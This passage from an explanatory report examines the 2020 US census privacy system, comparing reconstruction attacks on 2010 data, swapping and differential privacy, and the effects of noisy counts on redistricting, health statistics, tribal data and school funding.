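| Reconstruction from the published 2010 tables | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95.2% |
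| Most common combination on the block | 2.42 million | 0.06 million | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's residents | 2.42 million | 0.49 million | 20.2% |
| Reconstruction after swapping 5% of homes | 3.19 million | 3.11 million | 97.4% |
| Reconstruction after swapping 50% of homes | 2.01 million | 1.57 million | 77.9% |
| Reconstruction from the 2020 system's output | 0.67 million | 0.15 million | 21.8% |

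This is much better evidence of disclosure than the 52 million, because guessing from the neighbours fails for these people. But it involves far fewer people, as the 2.30 million correct inferences cover 0.7% of the population. The 95% applies only to people for whom the attacker found a match. The attacker found no match for the other 28% of the group, which suggests that swapping protected many of them.

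With commercial data, 95.4% of the matches were correct, but this came to only 560,000 people. The test left out every commercial record that placed someone on the wrong block, which a real attacker could not do without the confidential census file. The team also used the confidential answers to decide who differed from their neighbours. An outsider would have to choose targets by their reconstructed race, which is sometimes wrong.

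Other choices also weakened the attack. The team used about 5 billion of the 150 billion published statistics and did not try to undo the swapping. Adding two of the race tables had raised the number of people on blocks with a single solution from 83 million to 97 million, so more tables would probably raise it further. The attack was correct more than half the time for the nearly 24 million people who differed from their neighbours and lived on blocks with fewer than 100 residents.

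Ruggles and Van Riper had also argued that an intruder could not tell which inferences were true. Dick, Dwork and colleagues answered this in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2023) with a different kind of attack, which ranks reconstructed records by confidence. Their program searches repeatedly, from random starting points, for datasets that fit the published statistics. Records that appear in more of the solutions are more likely to be real, so they rank higher. The attacker can then use only the top-ranked records, even when many different datasets fit the statistics. A high-ranked record probably exists in the confidential data, but the attacker still needs an outside file to identify the person.

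### Predicting race from protected data

An attacker can predict most people's race from the 2020 system's output too. Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *The use of differential privacy for census data*, tested this as part of a study of redistricting. They used a standard method that combines a voter's name with the racial make-up of the voter's block:

P(race | name, block) ∝ P(name | race) × P(race | block)

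Suppose a block is 80% White and 20% Black, and a surname is twice as common among Black people as among White people. The block's makeup gives odds of 4 to 1 that a resident is White. The surname halves those odds to 2 to 1, so the method puts the chance that a voter on the block with that surname is White at 67%.

Kenny and colleagues applied the method to 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, where voters state their race when they register. With full names and the original 2010 census data, it assigned the wrong race to 10.0% of voters. The error rate was 9.9% with the April 2021 demonstration data, which had differential privacy, and 10.3% with a noisier version. About 70% of these voters were White, so guessing White for everyone would have been wrong for about 30%.

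The predictions would hardly change without any one voter's census record, so their accuracy does not show that differential privacy failed. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think the Bureau should consider that accuracy when it weighs the benefits of noise against its drawbacks. In *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, Francis (2022) takes a similar view of a simpler method, which assigns each person the majority race on their block. He calls this method a "non-attack" because the Bureau means to publish the majority race accurately.

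The result weakens one argument for the new system. Someone who wants their race to stay unknown gains little from noise if their name and neighbourhood already reveal it. Noise benefits people whose race an outsider would guess wrongly from these alone. For the 3.36 million people in the table above, the 2020 system reduced the attacker's success to roughly the level of a random guess based on the block's residents. An average error rate for all voters hides this benefit, because most people resemble their neighbours.

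### Could the Bureau have kept swapping?

The experiments also tested heavier swapping, the obvious alternative to the 2020 system. Swapping 5% of homes left the statistics about as accurate as the official 2010 tables but gave the 3.36 million people almost no protection. It protected them less than the real 2010 method, which had concentrated on small blocks and unusual households. Swapping 50% of homes made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did, and the attacker was still correct for 1.57 million people, or 47% of the group, which is close to the share of homes that were not swapped.

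Ruggles and Van Riper had cited an earlier test as evidence that most matches were due to chance. In that test, swapping half the households lowered the match rate only from 44.6% to 42.7%. The later study found that swapping had a larger effect. With exact ages, 46.8% of reconstructed records matched a real one after 5% swapping, 32.7% after 50% swapping and 18.9% with the 2020 system.

The Bureau also considered going back to suppression. Under its 1980 rules, it would have withheld up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables, which would have made them useless for drawing districts. The comparison therefore favours the 2020 system, but the Bureau's own employees and contractors designed the attack and chose the alternatives. Outsiders can repeat the reconstruction from public data, but they need the confidential file to check the confirmed matches. *The 2010 Census Confidentiality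 Protections Failed, Here's How and Why*, an earlier version of the study, also warns that undiscovered attacks might still work against the new system.

In *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, Bailie, Gong and Meng (2025) proved that a form of swapping similar to the 2010 method satisfies a version of differential privacy. Their version compares only datasets that agree on all the figures that swapping leaves exact. Supporters of the change often say that the new method has a mathematical guarantee and the old one has none, but this result shows that the contrast is too simple.

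Suppose two households of the same size live on different blocks, and the Bureau swaps them with probability 5%. The published file shows each household on its true block with probability 95%. If each household actually lived on the other's block, the same file would appear with probability 5%. The ratio of these probabilities is 19, so ε = ln 19, or about 2.9. With a 50% chance of a swap, the ratio is 1 and ε is zero. The same principle applies to larger groups of matching households, but the calculation is more complicated.

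In this example, an ε of zero covers only which household lives where, so it does not mean perfect privacy. Swapping moves whole households, so it never separates a person's age and sex from their race. An attacker who recognises a household by its members' ages can still learn their race, whichever block the file puts them on. The number of households of each size on each block also stays exact, so the guarantee does not cover those counts.

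Bailie, Gong and Meng apply the same analysis to the TopDown Algorithm, whose guarantee must also be qualified because of its invariants. They calculate that swapping would have had a smaller nominal privacy loss in 2020 but would have left many more figures exact. Comparing the two methods by ε can therefore be misleading, because they differ in how much they leave exact as well as in how much randomness they add. The simulated attacks are useful for comparing the methods because they test both on the same people.

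### Possible disclosure and actual harm

Ruggles and Van Riper doubt that anyone would bother with such an attack. The census asks for basic facts, many of which an intruder could find more easily in voter or property records. Abowd and colleagues respond that race was only an example. Tables about households might reveal that someone is in a same-sex marriage, has an adopted child, lives alone in old age or has more people in the home than the lease allows. These facts are harder to guess from the neighbours and could do more damage, but the team did not try to reconstruct them. An attack is also easier now that the team has published its code.

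Abowd's declaration describes a different harm, in which people stop answering the census because they no longer trust the Bureau. In a Bureau survey before the 2020 census, 28% of respondents were extremely or very concerned about the confidentiality of their answers. Abowd told the court that a disclosure would certainly lower response rates, but the simulated attacks did not test whether it would.

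The attacks show that the 2010 tables disclosed the race and Hispanic origin of some people whom an outsider would otherwise have guessed wrongly. Title 13 prohibits such a disclosure whether or not it harms anyone, so the Bureau had reason to act without evidence of a real attack. Whether the protection was worth the loss of accuracy also depends on how often anyone would attempt an attack and what it would do to the people identified, neither of which the simulations estimate.

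## Re-running redistricting with noisy counts

Researchers tested how noise affects elections by having software draw thousands of electoral maps from noisy 2010 counts, then measuring the same maps with the official 2010 figures. The tests bear on the legal requirements that districts have roughly equal populations and that states not draw them in ways that weaken the votes of racial minorities.

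### Equal populations and polarised voting

Since the 1960s the Supreme Court has required an elected body's districts to have about the same number of residents, so that votes carry about the same weight. The rule is strictest for the House of Representatives, where states must justify even very small differences. More than half the states balance their congressional districts to within one person. *Census TopDown* (Cohen, Duchin and colleagues, 2021) reports that after the 2010 census, each of Alabama's seven districts had 682,819 or 682,820 residents. The paper adds that no official rule requires such precision, and in 2012 the Court accepted a difference of 0.79% that served a legitimate aim.

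State legislative districts can differ more in population than congressional districts. States usually don't have to justify a gap of up to 10% between the largest and smallest districts, but a larger gap creates a presumption of discrimination. Simulation studies usually measure how far each district is from the average population, so a 5% deviation in either direction corresponds to roughly a 10% gap by the courts' measure.

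Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act prohibits maps that dilute minority votes. Under *Thornburg v. Gingles* (1986), people who challenged a map first had to show three things:

- the minority was large and compact enough to form a majority in a reasonably drawn district
- its members tended to vote for the same candidates
- the white majority usually voted as a bloc to defeat those candidates

Challengers normally met the first condition by drawing an illustrative map with an extra majority-minority district, where the minority made up more than half the voting-age population. The other two conditions concern racially polarised voting. Because ballots are secret, experts infer it from the results in precincts, the small areas for which officials report votes. Suppose a candidate wins 30% of the vote in precincts with no Hispanic residents, and this rises steadily with the Hispanic share of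 residents, reaching 90% where everyone is Hispanic. An expert would fit a line through the precincts and estimate that 30% of non-Hispanic voters and 90% of Hispanic voters supported the candidate. Both the illustrative maps and the fitted lines use census counts by race.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) made such cases much harder to win. Challengers may no longer use race as a criterion in drawing illustrative maps, and those maps must meet all the state's legitimate aims, including partisan ones. Their analysis of polarised voting must control for party. The evidence as a whole must support a strong inference that the state intentionally gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) reports Justice Elena Kagan's argument in dissent that a race-based motive is "nearly impossible"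 to prove.

*Callais* has already undone at least one earlier victory, a case won by Black voters in Mississippi that was supposed to lead to special elections for the state supreme court under new maps (Bedillion, 2026, *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win*). An election-law scholar interviewed in *WashU Expert* (Schoenherr, 2026) expects the consequences to last well beyond the 2026 midterms. Experts still need census counts by race to show that the three conditions are met, but small errors in those counts are now less likely to decide a case than a lack of evidence about intent.

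### Simulated maps from the April 2021 data

Kenny and colleagues used the two sets of demonstration data that the Bureau released in April 2021. The results below come from the more accurate set, but even that set had less than half the final privacy-loss budget.

The average precinct's population changed by 18 people, or about 1%. Most of this looked random, since a statistical model based on each precinct's racial mix, party vote, turnout and population density explained only 9% to 12% of the variation. The explained part showed a clear pattern in which racially mixed precincts tended to lose people and uniform ones tended to gain them. Moderately Democratic precincts also lost people, which must reflect the link between party and race because the census does not ask about party. Kenny and colleagues suspected that the Bureau's focus on the largest racial group in each area was partly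 responsible. Removing negative counts also moves people from mixed precincts to uniform ones.

These losses were small, typically 5 to 15 people per precinct, but they can add up when mixed precincts are next to each other. The average population change was 308 people across 70 congressional districts, but 2,151 in two districts around Philadelphia.

To test whether districts drawn from the noisy data would have equal populations, the team used that data to draw 10,000 maps of Pennsylvania's 18 congressional districts, keeping each district within 0.1% of the average, or about 700 people. By the official counts, 9,915 of the maps broke that limit. A map broke it if even one district did, and the errors around Philadelphia were three times the limit. In the map Pennsylvania had adopted, the largest gap was 283 people by the official counts and 2,287 by the noisy ones. In Louisiana's state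 Senate map, the largest deviation rose from 4.97% to 5.07% with the noisy counts, just over the state's 5% guideline. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the noise made it "impossible to follow the principle of One Person, One Vote" as courts currently interpret it.

The effects on race and party varied by place. Noise made no visible difference to the partisan make-up of simulated congressional districts in North and South Carolina, but it removed one sign of partisan gerrymandering in the South Carolina House. The team also re-examined a voting-rights case about the school board in East Ramapo, New York, where it had to infer voters' race from their names and addresses. Of 10,000 simulated maps, 6,774 had two districts with a Black or Hispanic majority in the official data. With the noisy data, 56% of those maps appeared to have only one.

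Sam Wang and Ari Goldbloom-Helzner of Princeton University criticised an earlier version of the study, *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting* (2021). Their comment is an exhibit in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Defendants’ Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Supplement Thomas Bryan’s Supplemental Report* (2021), a filing in Alabama's lawsuit over the new system. They objected that Kenny and colleagues had sometimes compared separate sets of simulated maps, so chance in the simulation might explain some of the differences. They also thought the partisan effects were too small to matter compared with the choices of the politicians who draw real maps.

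In their own test, Wang and Goldbloom-Helzner drew 10,000 maps of the Alabama House and measured each one with both the noisy and the official data. The largest population deviation changed by a fraction of a percentage point. In districts with a Black share of 50.0% to 50.5%, that share changed by less than 0.2 points. They argued that a change from 50.1% to 49.9% would not affect who wins, which is surely right, but it could matter in court because the first *Gingles* condition requires a majority.

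The two groups used data with the same privacy budget, and their numbers are compatible, since a rise from 4.97% to 5.07% is also a fraction of a percentage point. They disagreed about whether crossing a legal limit by so little matters.

Wang and Goldbloom-Helzner also objected that the official 2010 data were not the truth, because swapping had altered them. This is a fair criticism of the results on race, but it does not apply to those on equal population because, as Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022) replied in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, swapping left every block's total unchanged. They conceded that some language in their working paper had been "too strong". In a comment under Sippy's *What is differential privacy and could it affect redistricting?* (2021), Wang also thought they had moderated their statements, but the journal version of the paper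 kept the word "impossible".

### Why errors matter less in larger districts

Suppose a district has 100 blocks of 50 residents each, and each block's count has an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 people, or 10%. The error in the district's population then has a standard deviation of 5 × √100 = 50 people, or 1%. Adding blocks increases the total error, but more slowly than the population, which the University of Chicago's *Differential Privacy and Redistricting* loosely describes as the noise cancelling out at the aggregate level. A bias doesn't shrink in this way. If every block loses one person, the district loses 100, or 2% of its population, the same percentage as each block. This is why the losses in mixed precincts worried Kenny and colleagues more than the random errors did.

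The TopDown Algorithm reduces error further because it makes blocks add up to larger units that it has measured separately. Cohen and colleagues worked out the effect for a simplified version that allows negative and fractional counts. Let w be the share of a census unit's blocks that lie in the district. Below the national level, each unit then adds the following amount to the district's error:

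(w for the unit − w for the larger unit that contains it) × the unit's noise

If a block group lies entirely inside the district, w is 1 for the group and for each of its blocks, so the difference is zero and the noise in those blocks has no effect. If the district contains half the blocks in a group, each of those blocks adds half its noise and each of the other blocks subtracts half. Block noise therefore matters only where the district boundary splits a block group, and block-group noise matters only where the boundary splits a tract.

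An oddly shaped district has a long boundary, which usually splits many census units, but a neatly shaped district can also have large errors. Cohen and colleagues compared two ways of dividing an idealised version of Dallas County into four districts. They scored each district by summing the squared differences in the formula, because the variance of the district's error is nearly proportional to that sum. Districts that kept large census units whole scored about 91, while perfectly square districts averaged at least 264, so their errors were at least 1.7 times as large. This relationship was weaker in tests with the actual algorithm. Very small districts gain least from aggregation, since they have few errors to offset one another and may not contain a single whole block group.

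### Polarised voting in Dallas County

Cohen and colleagues could not use the confidential census file, so they worked with a reconstruction of the 2010 records for Texas that fitted the published tables. They ran an early version of the TopDown Algorithm on it with small privacy budgets, dividing an ε of between 0.25 and 2 among the geographic levels below the nation. They found that the noise posed little threat to population balance between districts at reasonable tolerances.

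They then tested polarised voting with the 2018 Democratic runoff for governor of Texas between Lupe Valdez and Andrew White. The table shows estimated support for Valdez among Hispanic and non-Hispanic voters in Dallas County. The noisy columns use ε = 1.

| Precincts in the analysis | No noise | Simplified algorithm | TopDown Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 827, with equal weight | 86.9% and 48.0% | 71.5% and 54.1% | 85.3% and 48.5% |
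| Only the 626 with at least 10 votes | 84.8% and 59.6% | 84.8% and 59.5% | 84.8% and 59.5% |
| All 827, weighted by votes | 86.6% and 58.8% | 86.7% and 58.8% | 86.5% and 58.7% |

With precincts weighted equally, the simplified algorithm reduced the gap between the two groups from 39 points to 17, which would make polarisation look much weaker than it was. The TopDown Algorithm hardly changed the average estimate, but estimates of Hispanic support varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 2 points. Weighting precincts by votes reduced that standard deviation to 0.1 points.

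Tiny precincts caused the problem. Of the 827 precincts, 201 had fewer than ten votes, and 99 had none. Where few people live, a small error in the count can greatly change the Hispanic share, and equal weighting gives such a precinct as much influence on the fitted line as one with thousands of voters. These precincts distorted the analysis even without noise, lowering estimated support among non-Hispanic voters from about 59% to 48%. Experts therefore already had a good reason to filter or weight their data before the Bureau changed anything.

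This evidence is encouraging because the polarisation remained visible even with a small privacy budget. But it comes from one county and an early program. Cianfarani and Cohen (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Impacts of Differentially Private Census Data*, point out that the final algorithm is very different and that nobody outside the Bureau can check how well the reconstructed records match the real ones. Cohen was an author of both papers.

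The test also predates *Callais*. A primary runoff lets researchers compare voters within one party, so it comes closer to what the Court now requires than a general election does. Cohen and colleagues found similar results in two general elections, the 2012 presidential election and the 2018 race for Texas comptroller, but a regression that only compares race with votes in a general election would no longer be enough.

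### The Bureau's accuracy target

The Census Bureau could not test the districts of the 2020s before they were drawn, so it used existing areas as stand-ins. *Assessing the Reliability and Variability of the TopDown Algorithm for Redistricting Data* gives the Bureau's accuracy target. In at least 95% of areas, the share of residents who belonged to the area's largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of the published 2010 figure. The target applied to block groups of 550 to 599 people, and to towns and similar places of 350 to 399.

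The Bureau based these sizes on conversations with the Justice Department and people who draw districts, who said that most redistricting takes place in jurisdictions of 2,500 people or fewer. A jurisdiction of 2,500 with four or five districts has 500 to 625 people in each, and a place with only 500 people is unlikely to have districts. The Bureau focused on the largest group because the first *Gingles* condition requires a minority large enough to form a majority in a district. It acknowledged that a group can be the second-largest in several neighbouring block groups and still form the basis of a district that combines parts of them.

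The April 2021 version of the algorithm met this target, and the Census Bureau found that it also produced reliable statistics for all congressional and state legislative districts. The Bureau ran it 25 times, and the variation between runs did not appear to affect legislative districts. Cianfarani and Cohen cite a later Bureau analysis of the final version, in which even block groups of 450 to 499 people met the five-point standard.

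Five points is a loose standard for very small districts. In a block group of 575 people, it allows an error of about 29 people. A group with 52% of the population could appear to have 48%, and so appear to lose its majority, without missing the target. The comparison also includes errors from swapping. Meeting the target shows that the data usually describe a small area's population well enough, but not that they put every small district on the correct side of a legal threshold.

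### The same tests at the final budget

Cianfarani and Cohen repeated the simulations with 2010 data from the final algorithm and extended them from one state legislative chamber to 93. They also measured the error in every congressional and state legislative district that states adopted after the 2010 census. The table gives the errors as a percentage of the average district population.

| Average district population | Number of districts | 90% of districts had an error of at most | Largest error |
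|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8,000 | 104 | 0.47% | 1.68% |
| 8,000 to 16,000 | 641 | 0.64% | 2.14% |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 1,057 | 0.39% | 1.37% |
| 32,000 to 64,000 | 2,010 | 0.23% | 0.69% |
| 64,000 to 128,000 | 1,392 | 0.15% | 0.48% |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 1,232 | 0.10% | 0.51% |
| 256,000 to 512,000 | 216 | 0.06% | 0.41% |
| 512,000 or more | 506 | 0.03% | 0.11% |

The last row includes the congressional districts. In April 2021 the two Philadelphia districts had errors of about 0.3%, but with the final settings no district of that size had an error above 0.11%. In the worst cases that is still hundreds of people, so districts that look equal to within one person are not equal in the confidential file. These errors would matter little to a state that allows a tolerance of 0.5%.

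In state legislatures, maps still crossed the legal limit often. In half of the 93 chambers, at least 40% of the maps that kept every district within 5% of the average population on the noisy data exceeded 5% on the official data. For the Louisiana Senate, the figure was 23.4%, even though the typical error was only 0.08% of a district's population, or about 93 people. A simple model shows how such small errors can produce that rate. Suppose district populations are spread evenly between 5% below and 5% above the average, and noise adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.08%. Each district then has about a 0.64% chance of crossing the limit. The Louisiana Senate has 39 districts, so the chance that at least one crosses it is 1 − 0.9936³⁹, or roughly 22%.

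If mapmakers stop slightly short of the limit, the noise almost never pushes a district over it. With a limit of 4.5% on the noisy data, none of 100,000 simulated Louisiana Senate maps exceeded 5% on the official data. The same was true in more than half of the 93 chambers, and a limit of 4% was enough in 90% of them. Meeting the standard in both versions of the data is therefore not "impossible" for state legislatures, though mapmakers lose a little freedom. The simulated maps were built mostly from whole precincts, so a map that splits precincts might need a different margin.

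The bias against mixed areas also mattered little at the district level. Among 876,800 simulated districts for the Georgia House, the correlation between racial uniformity and population error was 0.07. This does not conflict with the results of Kenny and colleagues, who found the bias in precincts, in data produced with less than half the final privacy budget.

Counts of majority-Black districts were more sensitive to the noise. When the software ignored race, 9% of the simulated Georgia House maps had a different number of such districts in the two datasets. When it tried to create as many as possible, 66% did, and the official data usually showed fewer than the noisy data. Such a search produces many districts that are just above 50% Black, where an error of a few dozen people can remove the majority. Cianfarani and Cohen also found that, in districts near the threshold, the Black majority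 was on average 22 people smaller in the official data. A search through noisy counts probably favours districts that the noise has pushed above 50%.

Challengers used to have good reason to search this way, but *Callais* now bars them from using race to draw illustrative maps, so the 9% figure is closer to current practice. A safety margin should help here too. The narrowest Black majority across the eleven illustrative maps in *Allen v. Milligan*, a 2023 Alabama case, was 256 people, which is more than the largest error in the Georgia simulation, 196.

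The East Ramapo result was the opposite, with fewer minority districts in the noisy data. That study covered a much smaller jurisdiction, used the April 2021 privacy budget and inferred race from names, any of which could explain the difference. For districts of a few hundred or a few thousand people, neither that case nor the Bureau's five-point target is enough to show that the final data are safe to use near a threshold. For congressional and state legislative districts, the studies all found that the errors are small and cause problems mainly when a map is right at a limit.

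### Why courts treat the counts as exact

The census has larger errors than those from the noise. Cianfarani and Cohen cite estimates that the 2020 census missed 3.30% of Black residents and 4.99% of Hispanic residents, while it overcounted White residents by 0.66%. If half the 116,000 people in an average Louisiana Senate district are Black and the national rate applies there, the census would have missed about 2,000 Black residents, roughly twenty times the typical error from noise. The noise is still an additional source of error, however.

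Districts also become less equal as people move. Among states with more than one congressional district, the largest deviation from equal population averaged 613 people in the 2000 census, which the states had used to draw the districts. In the 2010 census, the average for the same districts was 137,974, or about 19% of a district's population. States could keep using the old districts because the legal test uses populations from the last census, not current ones.

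In *Karcher v. Daggett* (1983), the Supreme Court called census counts "less than perfect" but also the only basis for good-faith attempts at equality, and it refused to let states use census error to excuse unequal districts. Nobody knows the true populations, so if general uncertainty were an excuse, a state could defend almost any small imbalance. But the Court has allowed for a specific, known error. In *Mahan v. Howell* (1973), it took account of about 18,000 people whom the census had counted at a naval base although they lived elsewhere. A state cannot make such a correction for random noise, because it does not know which districts gained people and which lost them.

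No court has decided whether the published counts or the confidential file should be the standard for equal population. Kenny and colleagues think a court might treat the noise differently from ordinary census error, because the Bureau deliberately adds it to figures it considers more accurate. Cianfarani and Cohen prefer the published counts, because nobody outside the Bureau can test a map against the confidential file. Mapmakers and courts have so far used the published counts. Kenny and colleagues wrote in their 2022 reply that they knew of no redistricting case since the 2020 census in which a mapmaker, expert witness or court had adjusted for the noise. If the published counts are the standard, a map that balances them meets the equal-population requirement, even if its districts are slightly less equal than they appear.

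## Errors for small groups, rural places and public funding

The Census Bureau tuned the 2020 system mainly for redistricting, where the typical error is a tiny share of a district's population. Health departments, tribes and rural counties often need figures for much smaller groups. An error of five people is 10% of the population in a village of 50, but 0.1% in a town of 5,000.

Such errors can be random or systematic. Random errors make the figure for a single village unreliable, but they largely cancel when many places are combined, as in large districts. Systematic errors do not cancel in this way, so they can also distort comparisons between whole classes of places, such as rural and urban counties.

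Most of the evidence on small groups comes from the 2010 demonstration data. The versions released in 2019 and 2020 had much smaller privacy-loss budgets than the published census, so their results are a poor guide to its errors.

### Errors by race and ethnicity

The official 2010 figures are exact for total population, but swapping made the race figures inexact. *Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using the noisy measurements, which are the counts after noise is added but before post-processing. The Bureau released a set of these measurements for the 2010 demonstration data in April 2023.

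The noise in these measurements averages zero, so their average over thousands of places is close to the true average. To estimate the average bias of the final counts, the team subtracted the noisy measurement from the final count in each place, which cancels out the unknown true count, and then averaged the differences.

Estimating the typical size of the errors took another step, since a noisy measurement and the final count derived from it share some of the same noise. The team used final counts from a separate run of the algorithm, which the Bureau had released in 2021:

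mean squared error = average of (final count − noisy measurement)² − variance of the noise

If the squared differences average 109 and the noise has a variance of 100, the remaining 9 is the mean squared error of the final counts, so the typical error is about three people. The same subtraction works for the swapped counts. When the noise is large, the result is imprecise and can be negative, in which case the team set it to zero. The estimates by race are therefore rough.

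With the final settings, the count of a racial group in a block was typically off by about three people. The median inhabited block had 23 residents, so the error could exceed the size of a small group. Errors were larger for Hispanic and multiracial people, especially in the noisy measurements. Kenny and colleagues attribute the larger errors for Hispanic people to the small share of the privacy budget assigned to the question on Hispanic origin.

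The average bias was close to zero for every racial and ethnic group the team examined. Total population counts were still biased against large and racially mixed areas, but only by one to three people on average, and tracts showed no link between bias and racial mix.

Swapping and the 2020 system produced errors of similar size for racial groups in nearly all the comparisons. In the largest cities and towns, swapping tended to overcount White residents and undercount Hispanic, Black and Asian residents, and the 2020 system had a smaller average bias. Swapping was more accurate for total population, which it left exact. These results give little support to the view that differential privacy, with the final privacy budget, was much worse for minorities than swapping. Users may have thought so partly because the Bureau had never published the errors from swapping.

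Counts for individual places can be biased even when the average bias is near zero. Kenny and colleagues compared the errors in total population from the two runs of the algorithm. If the errors were purely random, a place's errors in the two runs would be uncorrelated. The correlation was −0.007 for tracts, but it was 0.57 for cities and towns and 0.62 for block groups, because post-processing treats the same place similarly each time.

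For the voting-age population of cities and towns, the correlation between errors in different runs was 0.63. Kenny and colleagues squared this and concluded that about 40% of the variance was systematic, but that estimate is probably too low. If each town's error has a fixed part and a random part that changes with each run, the correlation equals the fixed part's share of the variance, or 63%. By either estimate, averaging many runs would not remove much of a typical town's error.

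The Bureau estimates that missed and wrongly included residents cause an average error of 0.4 people in blocks with one to nine residents, and 14.5 in blocks with more than 1,000. In the Bureau's test, the 2020 privacy system added an average error of 3.3 people in the smallest blocks, making it a larger source of error there than missed and wrongly included residents.

### Death rates for minority and rural populations

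A death rate is the number of deaths divided by the number of residents. Health researchers usually take the number of residents from the census or from estimates based on it. If that number is too low, the death rate will be too high. Even unbiased noise can raise the average rate slightly. If two of a village's 50 residents die, the true rate is 4%. A count of 45 residents gives 4.44% and a count of 55 gives 3.64%, which average 4.04%.

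Alexis Santos-Lozada, a population scientist at Pennsylvania State University, compared county death rates based on the official 2010 counts with rates based on the first demonstration data, from October 2019. He presented the results at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *2020 Census Data Products* (2020). The rates changed little for the total population and for non-Hispanic White residents, but much more for Black and Hispanic residents. *How differential privacy will affect our understanding of health disparities* (2020), which he wrote with two colleagues, also reports larger changes in less populous and less urban areas, again mostly for Black and Hispanic residents.

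*Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor Provision* gives two examples as ratios, where 100 means both datasets produce the same death rate. The ratio for Black residents of McCulloch County, Texas, was 75.9. For a simple death rate, this means the noise had cut the count of the county's Black residents by 24%, which raised the rate by about a third. The ratio for Hispanic residents of Clarke County, Virginia, was 121.4, so their death rate looked too low. The ratios for White residents of the two counties were 100.3 and 99.8. Someone comparing racial groups in either county could have mistaken the noise for a real difference in health.

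Early versions also produced some absurd results, such as raising the population count of Kalawao County, Hawaii, from 90 to 716, according to Route Fifty's *Researchers raise concerns with differential privacy use on census data* (2020). Using the May 2020 demonstration data, Hauer and Santos-Lozada later found that the noise could push COVID-19 death rates above 100% by reducing a group's count below its number of deaths. The distortion was greatest for groups of fewer than 1,000 people, which made up 60% of the racial groups in their county data.

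*Impacts of census differential privacy for small-area disease mapping* (Li, Coull and colleagues, 2023), a later comparison, is more reassuring. It covered deaths before age 65 in the census tracts of Massachusetts and Georgia, using the demonstration data of 2019, 2020 and August 2022, when the budget was larger. For each tract and racial group, it calculated the expected number of early deaths from the group's population and ages. In Massachusetts, where 6.6% of residents were Black, the 2019 and 2020 data usually made this number too low for Black residents, so their death rates looked too high. The 2022 data removed the bias, although the errors still varied more for Black residents than for White residents. In Georgia, where 30.5% of residents were Black, the two groups had similar errors.

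Li and colleagues found nearly the same statewide gaps with all four sets of population counts. After adjusting for poverty, early death rates were 16% to 17% higher for Black residents than for White residents in Massachusetts, and 8% higher in Georgia. These estimates combine many tracts, so random errors largely cancel. Errors would not cancel in the same way for a health department trying to find the single worst-affected tract.

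Rural counties have a similar problem, because many have few residents from any one minority. In 2010 demonstration data from the finalised algorithm, county totals and counts of White residents stayed close to the official figures, but discrepancies for Black, Hispanic and American Indian residents grew sharply from urban to rural areas. The official counts also contain errors from swapping, so these discrepancies do not directly measure the new system's errors.

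### American Indian and Alaska Native communities

Tribal governments, which are the main employer in some rural areas, use census figures to plan housing and services. *New 2020 Census Rules Make It Harder to Navigate Native American Data* (Gregg, Trostle and Liebler, 2023) compared the official 2010 counts for reservations, Alaska Native villages and similar areas with demonstration data from April 2023. In the demonstration data, total population was about right on average, but it tended to be too low for areas with 11 to 50 residents.

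Counts for individual areas could still be far off. Among the smallest areas, several counts fell by 25% and some rose by about 20%. Counts for some areas with 500 to 1,000 residents changed by 8% to 13%. Counts of people who reported American Indian or Alaska Native as their only race varied more, from a gain of 20% to a loss of 38%. These are the extremes, and the race figures include errors from the swapping used in 2010. But a tribe that needs to know whether its own population has grown can't reduce the error by averaging its figures with those of other tribes.

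Counts for the same reservations also have a large error unrelated to privacy. Gregg and colleagues cite an estimated error of 5.6% in the 2020 count of Native people on reservations, where the census has long missed people. On a reservation with 1,000 Native residents, that is 56 people. The undercount is systematic, so combining reservations does not remove it.

For individual tribes, the Bureau reduced the amount of detail as well as adding noise. In 2010, it published 71 tables for a tribe in any area where at least 100 people reported belonging to it, and nothing where fewer did. For a 2020 file with detailed figures on ethnic groups and tribes, the Detailed Demographic and Housing Characteristics File A, the level of detail depends on the group's noisy population. Gregg and colleagues described these rules shortly before the file came out:

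| Published for each tribe | Noisy population in the nation or a state | Noisy population in a county, tract, town or tribal area |
|---|---|---|
| Total only | under 500 | 22 to 999 |
| Total and 4 age groups per sex | 500 to 999 | 1,000 to 4,999 |
| Total and 9 age groups per sex | 1,000 to 6,999 | 5,000 to 19,999 |
| Total and 23 age groups per sex | 7,000 or more | 20,000 or more |

Gregg and colleagues applied the rules to the 2010 figures. At the national level, about 40% of the tribes and groups of tribes with detailed data would have received only a total population count. Within reservations and other tribal areas, the share would have been more than 80%. The Prairie Island Indian Community, with 394 people in 2010, would have gone from 104 age categories for each sex to a single number.

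However, the new rules also gave some very small groups their first published totals, and the Bureau set the file's accuracy targets as margins of error (Census Bureau, 2023). The planned 95% margin for a tribe's total was three people at the national or state level and 11 in smaller areas. With a margin of 11, a published total of 1,100 on a reservation is accurate to within 1%, but a total of 22 only to within 50%. The tribe at least knows this margin, whereas the redistricting file comes with no margins of error.

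### How noise affects school funding

The federal Title I programme gives school districts money according to how many children in poverty they have. The Bureau's estimates of these numbers already contain errors, partly because they rely on survey samples. In *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, Steed, Liu and colleagues (2022) asked how much funding goes to the wrong districts because of these errors, and how much more would be misdirected if the Bureau added noise. They studied a hypothetical use of differential privacy with ε = 0.1, not the 2020 census system. This is a very small privacy budget for a single count. The noise from the Jessie example would have a standard deviation of 14 people at this setting.

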